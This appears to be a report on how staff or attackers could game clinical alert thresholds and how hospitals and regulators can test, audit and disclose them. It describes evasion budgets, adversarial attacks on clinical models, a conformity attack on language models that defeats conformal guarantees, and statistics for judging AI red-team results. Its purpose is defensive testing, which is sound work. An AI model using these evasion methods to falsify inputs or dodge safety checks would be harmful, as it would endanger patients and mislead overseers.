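*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is a useful example for the last two steps. It measures evasion at five sizes of change, runs each configuration five times, and compares the calculated changes with random noise of the same size. In a clinical test, the random changes would show how much damage honest mistakes do. If random errors of one breath a minute stopped nearly as many alerts as deliberate changes of the same size, careless recording would be a bigger problem than gaming.

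#### A worked example

Suppose a tool escalates every case that scores 7 or more, and a hospital tests it on 200 such cases. 48 of them score 7, 40 score 8, 36 score 9, and the rest score higher. Two attackers can see the scores, and each can remove the same fixed number of points, spread over the records as they like. One attacker knows the threshold, while the other knows only that it is 6 or 7 and so lowers each chosen record to 5, which is below both.

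| Budget (score points removed, all numbers invented) | Evaded, threshold unknown | Evaded, threshold known | Added by disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 5 percentage points |
| 60 | 30 (15%) | 54 (27%) | 12 percentage points |
| 200 | 82 (41%) | 112 (56%) | 15 percentage points |

With a budget of 60 points, the attacker who knows the threshold takes one point off each of the 48 cases that score 7 and two points off six that score 8, for a total of 54 cases. The other attacker takes two points off each case that scores 7, which uses up the budget after 30 cases. Disclosing the threshold therefore adds 24 cases, or 12 percentage points.

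The shared budget gives both attackers a reason to change each record no more than necessary. If they could change every record as much as they liked, the test would show no effect of disclosure, because attackers need the threshold only to know when they have changed a record enough.

The test must also specify how the less informed attacker handles uncertainty. A bolder attacker could guess that the threshold is 7 and also succeed in 54 cases, but the same changes would all fail if the threshold were 6. Averaging the results over several possible thresholds would keep a lucky guess from deciding the outcome.

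Both attackers should work on the same cases, because this gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their evasion rates. Here, the better-informed attacker succeeds on every case where the less informed one does, and a rough 95% range for the difference is 7.5 to 16.5 percentage points. If each attacker had a separate group of 200 cases, the range would be about 4 to 20 points.

The test could usefully include a third attacker, who doesn't know the threshold but can try entries and see the result. In this example, one well-chosen trial would reveal whether the threshold is 6 or 7, after which this attacker would do as well as the one who knew it from the start. The 12 points therefore measure the benefit of secrecy only when attackers can't experiment. They also don't estimate how often staff would falsify records, because the test assumes the attacker wants to.

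A hospital that worries about false alerts can run the same test in reverse, starting with cases that shouldn't escalate.

### An audit by AI agents

Many hospitals have no staff who could write the software for such a test. Eniolade examined whether AI agents that can run commands on a computer could carry out a security audit in their place. Each agent received a trained clinical model, patient data and written instructions, and had to write the code and report the results. The audit combines four components into a score from 0 to 100.

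| Component | Weight | What the agent measures |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 35% | How much worse the model ranks patients after a small calculated change to their records |
| Membership inference | 25% | How well an attacker can tell which patients were in the training data |
| Calibration | 20% | How far predicted risks differ from actual rates |
| Boundary walk | 20% | How many small steps it takes to change a prediction |

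The boundary walk comes closest to a threshold test. It takes the records of 50 correctly classified patients and moves each one in small steps towards the nearest patient of the opposite class. The walk ends when the prediction changes or after 100 steps, and the score is higher when it takes more steps. The score measures something like the margin, but only in one direction. The test doesn't search for the easiest change that would alter the prediction, or consider who could alter the inputs and whether the altered record makes sense.

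A model can do well on the boundary walk and still be easy to attack. The simplest breast-cancer model scored 0.974 out of 1 on the walk and 0.004 on the one-step attack. Its inputs are in raw units, so the walk's 100 small steps may not have moved them far enough to change the prediction.

The task had six variants. Three used the breast-cancer data, and three used intensive-care records to predict death in hospital from eight inputs, including breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. For each dataset, one variant used a simple model, one used a model with adjusted probabilities, and one used a model trained on attacked records to make it more resistant. Three AI models each audited every variant three times, for a total of 54 runs.

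| AI model | Fully correct audits | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 11 of 18 | $27 |

GPT-4o produced no report in five runs and an empty file in another. In the seventh failed run, it got all four components right but added them up wrongly, reporting a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. A hospital that looked only at the final score could easily miss an error like that.

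A completed audit shows that the agent followed the instructions correctly. The instructions included the scoring formula and an outline of each attack, so the agents didn't have to work out how somebody might game the model, which is the harder part of testing a clinical tool. Eniolade marked the agents' figures against a solution prepared in advance. Even on this task, 18 successes out of 18 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 15%.

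The score is a weaker guide to safety than the agents' accuracy might suggest. Its weights come from a companion preprint by Eniolade, and nobody has independently validated them. Membership inference and calibration make up 45% of the total, but neither measures resistance to altered inputs. By the published formula, a model that failed the one-step attack completely and did perfectly on everything else would score 65, just enough for a "conditional" verdict instead of "not recommended". The separate components are much more useful than the total for anyone worried about gaming.

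### Detectors for altered readings

Some defences check readings before the clinical model uses them. *ROAST* describes a way to train anomaly detectors, which learn the pattern of normal readings and flag any that don't fit. Patients differ so much that a detector trained on all of them can learn a range of "normal" broad enough to include altered readings.

The method simulates an attack on every patient, finds the group whose readings the attack changes least, and trains the detector only on that group. It also adds some of the group's altered readings to the training data, because a detector trained on a narrow set of normal readings would raise too many false alarms.

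The researchers tested detectors for three neural-network models, which predict blood glucose, death and sepsis. Compared with training on everyone's normal readings, the method raised detection by a relative average of 16.2% for a black-box attack and 3.9% for a white-box attack. The largest relative gains for the black-box attack were 27.8% for the glucose model, 89.8% for the mortality model and 3.1% for the sepsis model.

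The absolute figures are more modest. The method caught 71% of altered readings in the more vulnerable patients, up from 65%, averaged over all three models, four attacks and five types of detector.

The 89.8% gain also came from a fairly easy test. The attack on the mortality model replaced pacemaker rates with values from 150 to 200 beats a minute, but the highest genuine value in the data was 130. A fixed upper limit would have caught every false value without machine learning.

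The gains came with few extra false alarms under the black-box attack, where precision (the share of flags that were correct) fell in only one of nine combinations of model and detector, by about 5%. Results varied more under the white-box attack, where one detector's precision fell from 60% to 39% and another's stayed at 99.96%.

Precision would probably be much lower on a real ward, where few readings are altered. Suppose a detector catches 70% of altered readings and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If half of all readings are altered, 93% of its flags are correct. If only one in 1,000 is altered, there are about 71 wrong flags for every correct one, and staff would soon stop checking the flags.

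The simulated attackers didn't know about the detector, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers who did could choose changes that are harder to spot. People who game a threshold make changes that are hard to spot even when they aren't trying to evade a detector, because a breathing rate of 24 instead of 25 looks normal. Anomaly detectors are therefore likely to work better against intruders who make large changes than against staff who lower a reading by one.

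### A certified limit on silenced alarms

A statistical guarantee can extend a test result to future cases under stated assumptions. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, used this approach to silence false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm. Their dataset contained 5,037 alarms from three American hospitals, and experts had judged 71% of them false. A neural network estimates the chance that each alarm is real, and the system then keeps the alarm, silences it or leaves it for review.

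The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of silenced alarms are real. To find a threshold that meets it, the researchers list candidate thresholds in advance and test each one on alarms they already know to be real or false. They count how many alarms the threshold silences and how many of those are real, then calculate the highest underlying share of real alarms that is reasonably compatible with those counts. The threshold passes if that share is 5% or less.

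A single candidate threshold would pass if it silenced 59 alarms and none were real. When there are many candidates, one may pass by luck, so the method sets a stricter standard for all of them. With 885 candidates, a threshold has to silence 191 alarms, none of them real. Trying more thresholds can therefore make it harder to certify any. In a strict version of the test, the full list of 885 produced a certified threshold in 1 of 15 runs. Choosing a shorter list on separate data raised this to 8 of 15.

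On the benchmark's official test set, a version with 59 candidates silenced about 75% of false alarms and 1.5% of real ones. The worst of three training runs silenced 256 of 345 false alarms and 3 of 137 real ones.

Doctors reading the guarantee would need to notice that it limits the share of silenced alarms that are real. This can differ greatly from the share of real alarms that the system silences. In another set of tests with a 10% limit, the system silenced 690 of 4,323 real alarms, or 16%.

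#### Why an adversary breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that alarms are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from the same population as the alarms used to choose the threshold. Even unmanipulated data don't fully meet this assumption, because several alarms can come from the same recording. Syed and Yasaei checked whether this mattered by resampling whole recordings and found that the same thresholds passed, but they treat the check as approximate.

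An attacker violates the assumption much more seriously by choosing which alarms to alter and how. The worst run silenced 259 alarms, 3 of them real. If an attacker had altered the signals behind 11 more real alarms so that the system silenced those too, it would have silenced 270 alarms, 14 of them real. That is 5.2%, which exceeds the limit. The original calculation would still be correct for a hospital without an attacker, and collecting more unaltered alarms wouldn't fix the problem.

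Statisticians can sometimes correct for a changed population by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack on language models that defeats this correction. The attack exploits the models' tendency to conform without changing the question. Because the old and new questions look the same, every case gets the same weight and the correction has no effect.

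*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) takes a more promising approach, with a guarantee that holds for every manipulation in a set the designer specifies in advance. If the set includes breathing rates that are off by one breath per minute, the guarantee covers a nurse who writes 24 instead of 25, but not one who writes 22. The designer has to make the same judgement as in step 2 of the threshold test, and the guarantee can't be relied on if that judgement is wrong.

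An overall limit can also hide a higher error rate in one group of alarms. With a 5% limit, 7.5% of silenced alarms without a usable pulse or blood-pressure signal were real (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% of those with a full set of signals (180 of 6,133). An attacker who could block those signals might move alarms into the group with the higher error rate, although Syed and Yasaei didn't test this.

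### What a low attack rate can establish

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and testers often report the share of attacks that succeed. A low share is reassuring only to the extent that the test could have exposed weaknesses if the system had them.

The number of cases limits what a test can show. If a tester tries 200 cases and every attempt at evasion fails, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 1.5%, using the usual 95% upper bound. Kaur (2026) does the same calculation for language models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With 520 test prompts and no failures, the upper bound is 0.57%. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, a test of that size would still find no failures 59% of the time. Tests of a few hundred cases therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

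Similar cases provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 200 cases are 20 patients with ten slightly different versions of each, the results within each group will tend to agree. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard correction that Kaur uses makes the 200 cases equivalent to about 105 independent ones. If an expert tries 100 wordings on a chatbot, adjusting each one after seeing the last answer, Kaur counts the whole sequence as one trial. A second trial would require somebody else to start from the beginning.

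The attack also has to be good enough to find a weakness if there is one. In Kaur's example, an attack would succeed against an unsafe system 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so its failure raises the odds that the system is safe ninefold. If the attack would instead succeed against a safe system 85% of the time, its failure raises those odds by only half. When testers report only how often an attack succeeds on unsafe systems, readers can't tell how much its failure should raise the odds.

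Kaur recommends a positive control, a system that testers already know to be vulnerable. For a clinical threshold test, this could be a simple formula for which testers can calculate the easiest evasion by hand. If they can't find that evasion with their test, their failure to evade the real tool is very weak evidence that it resists manipulation.

Eniolade's audit shows why a control is needed. The models trained on attacked records got perfect scores on the one-step attack for both datasets. They may resist the attack, but it uses a simpler substitute model to choose its changes, and those changes may have been useless. Eniolade acknowledges that the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

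Comparing attack success rates can mislead when the methods had different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method of attacking a language model succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, while the second had one final attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would work at least once in 392 independent attempts about 98% of the time. Anyone testing a triage chatbot whose answers vary should therefore report how many attempts they allowed per case.

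Scoring errors can also make two equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and an automated judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. Scoring errors matter little for a tool that either sounds an alarm or doesn't, but much more for a chatbot, where somebody has to decide whether the advice was urgent enough.

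If few attacks succeed in a test with a working control and enough independent cases, that is evidence that this kind of attacker seldom evades this version of the tool at this budget. Someone may still find a better attack, and one evasion that others can reproduce is enough to show that the tool is vulnerable.

### Monitoring after launch

Before launch, testers have to guess how people will behave, and people may take years to learn a rule. The number of falsified birth weights in Germany was still rising seven years after the payment thresholds came in. A hospital therefore needs a monitoring plan as well as a test before launch.

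#### Checking inputs against a second source

A second source is most useful when the person entering the data can't alter it. The Leipzig laboratory used such a source when it compared doctors' answers about dialysis with blood results. On a ward, software could compare a typed pulse with the bedside monitor's reading from the same minute. A payer could compare a measurement on a claim with the original test report.

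Breathing rates are harder to check because staff usually count them by hand and leave no other record. A second nurse could repeat the count within a few minutes for a random sample of patients, without seeing the first result. The two counts will often differ because patients change and people miscount, but these differences should go in both directions. If staff were recording low counts to avoid alerts, the first count would be lower than the second more often than it was higher, especially when the first was just below a scoring limit.

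The two sources also need to be separate in practice. In the heart-alarm benchmark, an attacker who controlled both signals could make them agree, so a check for agreement would not have detected the manipulation. Similarly, the Provenance Gate for language-model tools works only if the software can identify who supplied each piece of text.

#### Auditing near the threshold

Small lies are most useful near a threshold, so auditors should look there first. Suppose one record in 20 falls just on the side of a threshold that avoids an alert, and 5% of the records in this group are false. An auditor who checks 59 records from the group at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If all the hospital's false records are in this group, an auditor sampling from the whole hospital would need to check about 1,200 records for the same chance. A density test can help auditors choose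 which threshold to audit.

Auditors should still check some records with scores further from the cut-offs, because a false report of dialysis could add 11 points to a liver patient's score and move it well past a cut-off. Auditors should also review patients who became seriously ill without triggering an alert. Software can help by keeping earlier versions of each entry. An edit that moves a score from 7 to 6 may be a correction, but auditors should look more closely at a staff member who makes many such edits and hardly any in the other direction.

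Automatic monitoring of error rates can supplement these audits. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) reviews statistical methods that adjust as new cases arrive, and notes that their guarantees generally hold only in the long run or allow some deviation from the target. These methods also need to know which decisions were wrong, and in hospitals a falsified reading can hide an error unless somebody checks the reading or the patient later gets worse.

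#### Retesting after each change

A hospital should repeat the threshold test whenever the developer updates the model or anyone moves the threshold, adds an input or edits a language model's instructions. Publishing a previously secret threshold is also a reason to retest, even if the software hasn't changed.

Old test cases may miss a weak point created by a new threshold. In the worked example, if the threshold dropped from 7 to 6, cases that score 6 would need the least manipulation to evade it, but all 200 test cases score 7 or more. The hospital should rerun the old cases to compare versions and add new ones close to the new threshold.

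Detectors need updating too. *ROAST* groups patients by how they respond to a simulated attack, and according to the paper, these groups may go out of date as patients or attacks change. Rebuilding them requires rerunning the simulation, which took about 25 minutes per patient for the glucose model but less than three seconds for the other two.

Computing costs are unlikely to prevent regular retesting of simple models. In Eniolade's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited all six variants in about 25 minutes, at an average cost of less than a dollar each. Deciding which inputs people could plausibly change is more expensive and needs staff who know how the readings get into the record.

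## What regulators require to be disclosed and tested

Regulators often ask developers for a lot of information about how well a clinical tool works, but seldom for its decision threshold. None of the American or European rules below specifically requires anyone to test whether the staff or patients who supply the data can game the tool. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| Rule and status | Must the threshold be disclosed? | To whom? | Must anyone test resistance to manipulation? |
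|---|---|---|---|
| HTI-1, for US record software, in full until 28 December 2026 | No, only performance and other background | Clinical users | No, but developers must analyse risks to robustness and security |
| HTI-1 as cut back by HTI-5, from 28 December 2026 | No | No one | No |
| FDA decision-support guidance, final but non-binding | Not by name, but clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation | The clinician using the tool | No |
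| FDA cybersecurity law and guidance, in force | No | No one | Security testing for connected devices, mainly against intruders |
| Medicare Advantage coverage rule, in force since 2024 | Yes, if it is part of a plan's own coverage criteria | Everyone | No |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Not by name | Organisations that use the tool, with more for authorities | Resilience is compulsory, but the Act sets no particular test |

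### Predictive tools in American record software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to The National Law Review. In 2024, ONC's HTI-1 rule added requirements for predictive tools in that software. The rule's definition of these tools, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers any technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. It therefore includes simple statistical models as well as machine learning, but not a score whose points a committee chose by judgement.

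Under HTI-1, developers must give users a set of "source attributes" in plain language, on screen or through a link. These include the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its use of demographic data, and descriptions of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers must also report how well the tool performs. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urges clinicians to ask their managers and suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

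HTI-1 doesn't include the alert threshold among the attributes developers must disclose, so a developer can comply by reporting how well a model ranks patients without stating the score that triggers an alert. Some staff may see the threshold anyway, because the regulation reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires software to let "a limited set of identified users" configure the tools. HTI-1 also requires developers to analyse risks to a tool's robustness and security, among other qualities. They could consider gaming in that analysis, but nothing obliges them to try gaming the tool.

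HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, proposed dropping these duties in December 2025. The proposal as a whole received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026), and the American Hospital Association asked HHS to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

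ONC's final HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, deletes the source attributes, users' access to them and the risk-management duties, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The deletions take effect on 28 December. ONC gave way on much of the rest of HTI-5, removing only 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had wanted to remove. Some decision-support requirements remain, including one for collecting users' feedback, but that one applies to tools based on published evidence and not to predictive ones.

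ONC relied partly on reports that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. Those reports came from the developers who had to produce it. They also matter less than they may seem to, because hundreds of nurses can ignore a tool's validation results without harm if one person on the hospital's purchasing committee reads them carefully.

Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. Commenters warned that hospitals would have to check products themselves and that developers might sell them existing features as premium options, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC assumes that developers will spend their savings on innovation rather than on lower prices. A large hospital group can probably insist on disclosure, while a small rural hospital has less bargaining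 power and fewer staff to read what it gets. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but it is unclear whether that will bring new transparency requirements, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

### Software that clinicians can check

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in final form on 29 January 2026, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

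1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The first condition keeps heart-rhythm alarms under device regulation. Routine vital signs taken at separate times generally don't count as a pattern, so a program that adds up a NEWS2 score could meet the first condition. The third condition excludes tools that advise patients directly.

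The fourth condition comes closest to requiring disclosure of a threshold. If one program displays "no alert" and another displays "score 6, alert at 7, breathing rate 24 contributed 2 points", only the second lets a nurse see that one more breath a minute would have triggered a call to the emergency team. That gives her a good reason to count again, but it also shows a colleague who wants to avoid the call exactly what to write.

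FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by showing the inputs, how they built the algorithm, the validation results and the limits, according to CITI Program, a training organisation. The software should also give the clinician relevant facts about the particular patient and point out what is unknown, according to The National Law Review's summary. FDA doesn't make any single figure compulsory, and a developer could arguably do all this without publishing the threshold. But a clinician can hardly review the basis of an alert that depends on a cut-off without knowing how close the patient was to it.

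Disclosing a tool's reasoning is a condition for avoiding device regulation, so a developer can instead keep the reasoning hidden and seek clearance as a device. Emergency alerts generally need clearance because a clinician has no time to review their basis. A transparent tool that qualifies for the exemption also avoids FDA's cybersecurity review, even though transparency makes it easier to game.

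#### Cybersecurity for devices

Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to show that they have processes for keeping them secure and a plan for dealing with weaknesses found after launch. FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, finalized in 2023 and since revised, recommends modelling possible threats, testing how software handles malformed or unexpected inputs, and having testers try to break in. FDA guidance isn't binding, but a company that doesn't follow it still has to satisfy the law another way.

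These tests are relevant to intruders like those in the heart-alarm benchmark, but much less useful against staff. A nurse who writes 24 breaths instead of 25 has a valid login and enters a normal-looking number in the right box, so she can game the score even when every security control works. FDA could close much of this gap by asking developers to include authorised users among the threats and to run a threshold test like the one in the previous section.

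### Medicare Advantage has to publish its criteria

Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, may write internal criteria when Medicare's own rules don't fully settle whether a treatment is covered. They must publish these criteria, and since January 2024 the regulation has also required them to publish a summary of the evidence, a list of sources and their reasons for adopting the criteria. The duty covers written rules as well as software.

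The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told plans in 2024 that they could use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions, but not to apply unpublished criteria or to change published ones over time. If a plan covers home oxygen only below a certain blood oxygen saturation, for instance, that number is part of the criterion and the plan must publish it. These requirements address the earlier concern that an insurer could change a secret threshold to refuse more claims.

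A machine-learning model that only selects claims for closer inspection is probably different. The plan can argue that the model's cut-off isn't a coverage criterion because it doesn't decide what the plan covers. This distinction would be sensible, since a clinic needs to know which oxygen saturation qualifies a patient for supplemental oxygen but has no legitimate need to know which combination of codes will avoid inspection. The distinction fails if inspection nearly always ends in refusal, because the hidden cut-off then works as a coverage rule.

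The regulation doesn't require insurers to test whether people can game the published criteria. Insurers have a financial reason to check for false claims, but less reason to check whether their own staff misread records in ways that lead to refusals.

### The European AI Act

Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Software that only follows rules written by people, such as a NEWS2 calculator, generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

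Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to give the organisation using the system enough information to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The article doesn't mention thresholds. A hospital could reasonably argue that it can't interpret "high risk" without knowing where that category begins, but a provider might answer that a description of the category is enough.

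Patients don't receive these instructions. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but it applies to a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage and decisions on eligibility for public healthcare, though not medical devices as a class. A patient refused public healthcare may therefore have a right to learn the main reasons, but Article 86 gives no such right to a patient whose sepsis alert never sounded.

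Article 15 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, the kind of attack researchers have tested in laboratories. The wording clearly covers intruders but fits nurses, doctors and billing staff much less well, because they are authorised to enter data. The general duty of robustness might cover them. The article also doesn't specify what tests should assume an attacker knows, which inputs they can change or how many attempts they get, so two providers could both claim compliance after tests of very different difficulty.

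None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, device developers have to meet the more general software and security requirements of medical-device law.

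### What a good performance figure can hide

Most of these rules rely on documentation and performance figures, but two models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about a particular person. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer could exploit this to reverse a chosen person's result. The developer would change the model and not the person's data, so this falls outside this report's definition of gaming. They used records on credit, income and re-arrest, and a separate set on wildfires, none of which were clinical.

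They measured accuracy mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect. A developer could choose any model whose score was within a set tolerance of a reference model's:

*developer's Brier score ≤ (1 + tolerance) × reference model's Brier score*

With a tolerance of 1%, a large change to one patient's prediction can stay within the limit if the score is averaged over enough patients. Suppose the reference model scores 0.200, so the limit is 0.202, and the developer starts from that model. Raising the prediction for one healthy patient from 0.4 to 0.9 increases that patient's squared error from 0.16 to 0.81. Averaged over 2,000 patients, the increase is about 0.0003, well below the 0.002 allowed. Averaged over 200 patients, it is about 0.003, which exceeds the allowance.

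Chou and colleagues made changes like this by editing the model's internal values so that the target's prediction crossed a threshold of 0.5 and other people's predictions stayed the same. This method, which they call hard manipulation, could reverse the decision for all but one of the people in the four validation sets. The threshold itself did not change, so publishing it would not have revealed the manipulation.

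This result requires a model with at least about as many adjustable values as distinct cases. The re-arrest model had 24,000 decision trees for 5,278 people, and an inspector who opened the file would probably question that number. Chou and colleagues agree that access to the code, the data or the model file could expose such edits.

Soft manipulation is harder to expose. The developer trains many ordinary models, with different methods, settings and random starting points, and keeps one that gives the desired answer. The table shows how many people had at least one model within the 1% tolerance that gave the desired answer.

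| Data | People tested | Decision reversible, judged by Brier score alone | Decision reversible, with further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Re-arrest | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The further checks covered how well the model ranked people, whether its probabilities were realistic and, where the data allowed, whether it treated groups fairly. These checks helped, but many decisions could still be reversed. Different people may need different models, so one model could not necessarily reverse all the decisions counted in the percentages. Decisions about people close to the threshold are presumably the easiest to reverse. The developer had the most room to change decisions with the smallest dataset and the least with the largest. That pattern would be a concern for medical models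 trained on a few hundred patients, but four datasets are too few to establish it.

An audit catches hard edits and soft manipulation only if the auditor gets enough access. In the framework that Chou and colleagues propose, both pass if the auditor can only read documents or send test cases to the model. An auditor with the training data and code can find a hard edit but not soft manipulation, because rerunning the code produces exactly the model the developer chose. The auditor can catch soft manipulation only if the developer registered in advance how it would choose a model.

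On that scale, HTI-1's source attributes were documentation, which would not have revealed either practice. The AI Act guarantees documentation, with the model and its training data available on request or in some cases. Chou and colleagues examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards, and found no setting that required advance registration. Their survey had no category for medical devices, but it covered insurance and 11 court rulings. One ruling was in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, in which Medicare Advantage patients challenge an insurer's use of an algorithm in decisions about nursing care. The survey records access to documentation in that case.

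It is unknown whether any developer does this, and Chou and colleagues claim only that the capacity and incentive exist. In health care, the incentive seems strongest in a dispute over one expensive patient. An insurer could rerun the case on a newly trained model and report excellent accuracy, even if it chose that model for the answer it gave in that case. For deployed tools, they suggest the inexpensive remedy of keeping dated versions and judging a contested decision by the version that made it.

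### Weighing disclosure against secrecy

Clinicians need to know the threshold to interpret the absence of an alert. If a tool alerts at a score of 7, a patient who scores 6 deserves more attention than one who scores 1, but a screen that shows only "no alert" doesn't distinguish between them. Knowing the threshold helps most where scores are uncertain and staff can act on their own concern, as on a ward.

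Patients most need to know the threshold when they want to challenge a refusal. Suppose a plan pays for rehabilitation only if a patient walks less than 300 metres in six minutes, and it refuses a woman recorded at 310. If she knows the limit, she can point out that a small measuring error could have decided the case and ask for a repeat test, rather than only saying that the decision feels wrong.

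Independent researchers can't properly check a claim about missed cases without the cut-off. A hospital that finds a lower detection rate than the developer reported can't tell whether the model works less well there or the developer used a different cut-off. Checks for unequal treatment also need the cut-off, because a model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss more cases in one of them at the chosen cut-off.

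The argument for keeping thresholds secret is that people can't aim precisely at a number they don't know. Secrecy is most defensible against evasion, when the person entering the data can't see the result and try again. One possible example is an opioid-risk score that patients could influence through their answers.

Those conditions are rare because ward staff and billing offices see results every day. Secrecy then mainly hides the threshold from the patients, small clinics and researchers who see few results. It can also raise the error rate if the designer has already moved the threshold to allow for gaming, an effect Ghalme and colleagues call the "price of opacity". Developers may claim that a threshold is a trade secret, but it is almost useless to a competitor without the model.

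### Four ways to disclose, and who pays

| Policy | Who can check the tool | Who bears the main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything, including the threshold | Anyone with suitable data | Payers and hospitals that must audit entries near the threshold |
| Tell clinicians and auditors only | Hospitals and regulators | Patients who want to contest a decision, and outside researchers |
| Publish performance but no exact cut-off | Anyone, but only in part | Hospitals and researchers who can't reproduce the figures |
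| Let thresholds vary locally | Each hospital, for its own patients | Small hospitals, and patients whose care depends on where they are |

Full publication suits bedside scores, because the staff who could game them have to know the rule anyway. It also suits coverage criteria, which decide what people are entitled to. The organisation that runs the rule pays for checking, which it can better afford than a refused patient can. If it responds to gaming by making the threshold stricter, the burden shifts to honest patients, so it should normally spend money on audits first.

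**Disclosure to clinicians and auditors** is a form of staged disclosure, which gives different people different amounts of detail. It preserves clinical judgement and allows expert inspection, but offers little protection against gaming by clinicians or hospitals, who had the most opportunity to falsify data in the German cases. It makes most sense for tools that rely on patients' own answers. Even then, a patient who challenges a decision should be able to have an independent person compare the record with the threshold.

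Publishing performance without the cut-off can hide the cut-off from patients but not from hospitals. If a developer reports that its tool flags 20% of patients, a hospital that can see everyone's scores can estimate the cut-off by finding the score that separates the top fifth, while a patient who sees only one result can't. *Adversarial Multiplicity* also shows that a developer can report these figures and still choose a convenient model. This option is still much better than publishing nothing, and it would improve if the developer gave the exact operating point to anyone carrying out an independent validation.

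Local thresholds can be right for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as differences in staffing. They also stop an outsider from using one hospital's threshold at another, though local staff still learn their own hospital's. But they reduce the consistency that the Royal College of Physicians wants for NEWS2. If three hospitals set their alerts at 6, 7 and 8, a patient scoring 7 gets a response in only two of them.

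Each local threshold also needs local evidence. To estimate a true detection rate of about 80% to within 8 percentage points, a hospital needs around 96 real cases. A hospital with 480 such cases a year could collect them in about ten weeks, but one with 24 would need four years. Small hospitals would do better to share a threshold and pool their results, unless their staffing or patients differ enough to justify a separate one.

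Under any of these policies, the organisation running the tool should keep the records an investigator would need to reconstruct each decision. This requires little beyond storage, and it lets the investigator distinguish a false entry from a changed threshold or a replaced model, even if the threshold is never made public.
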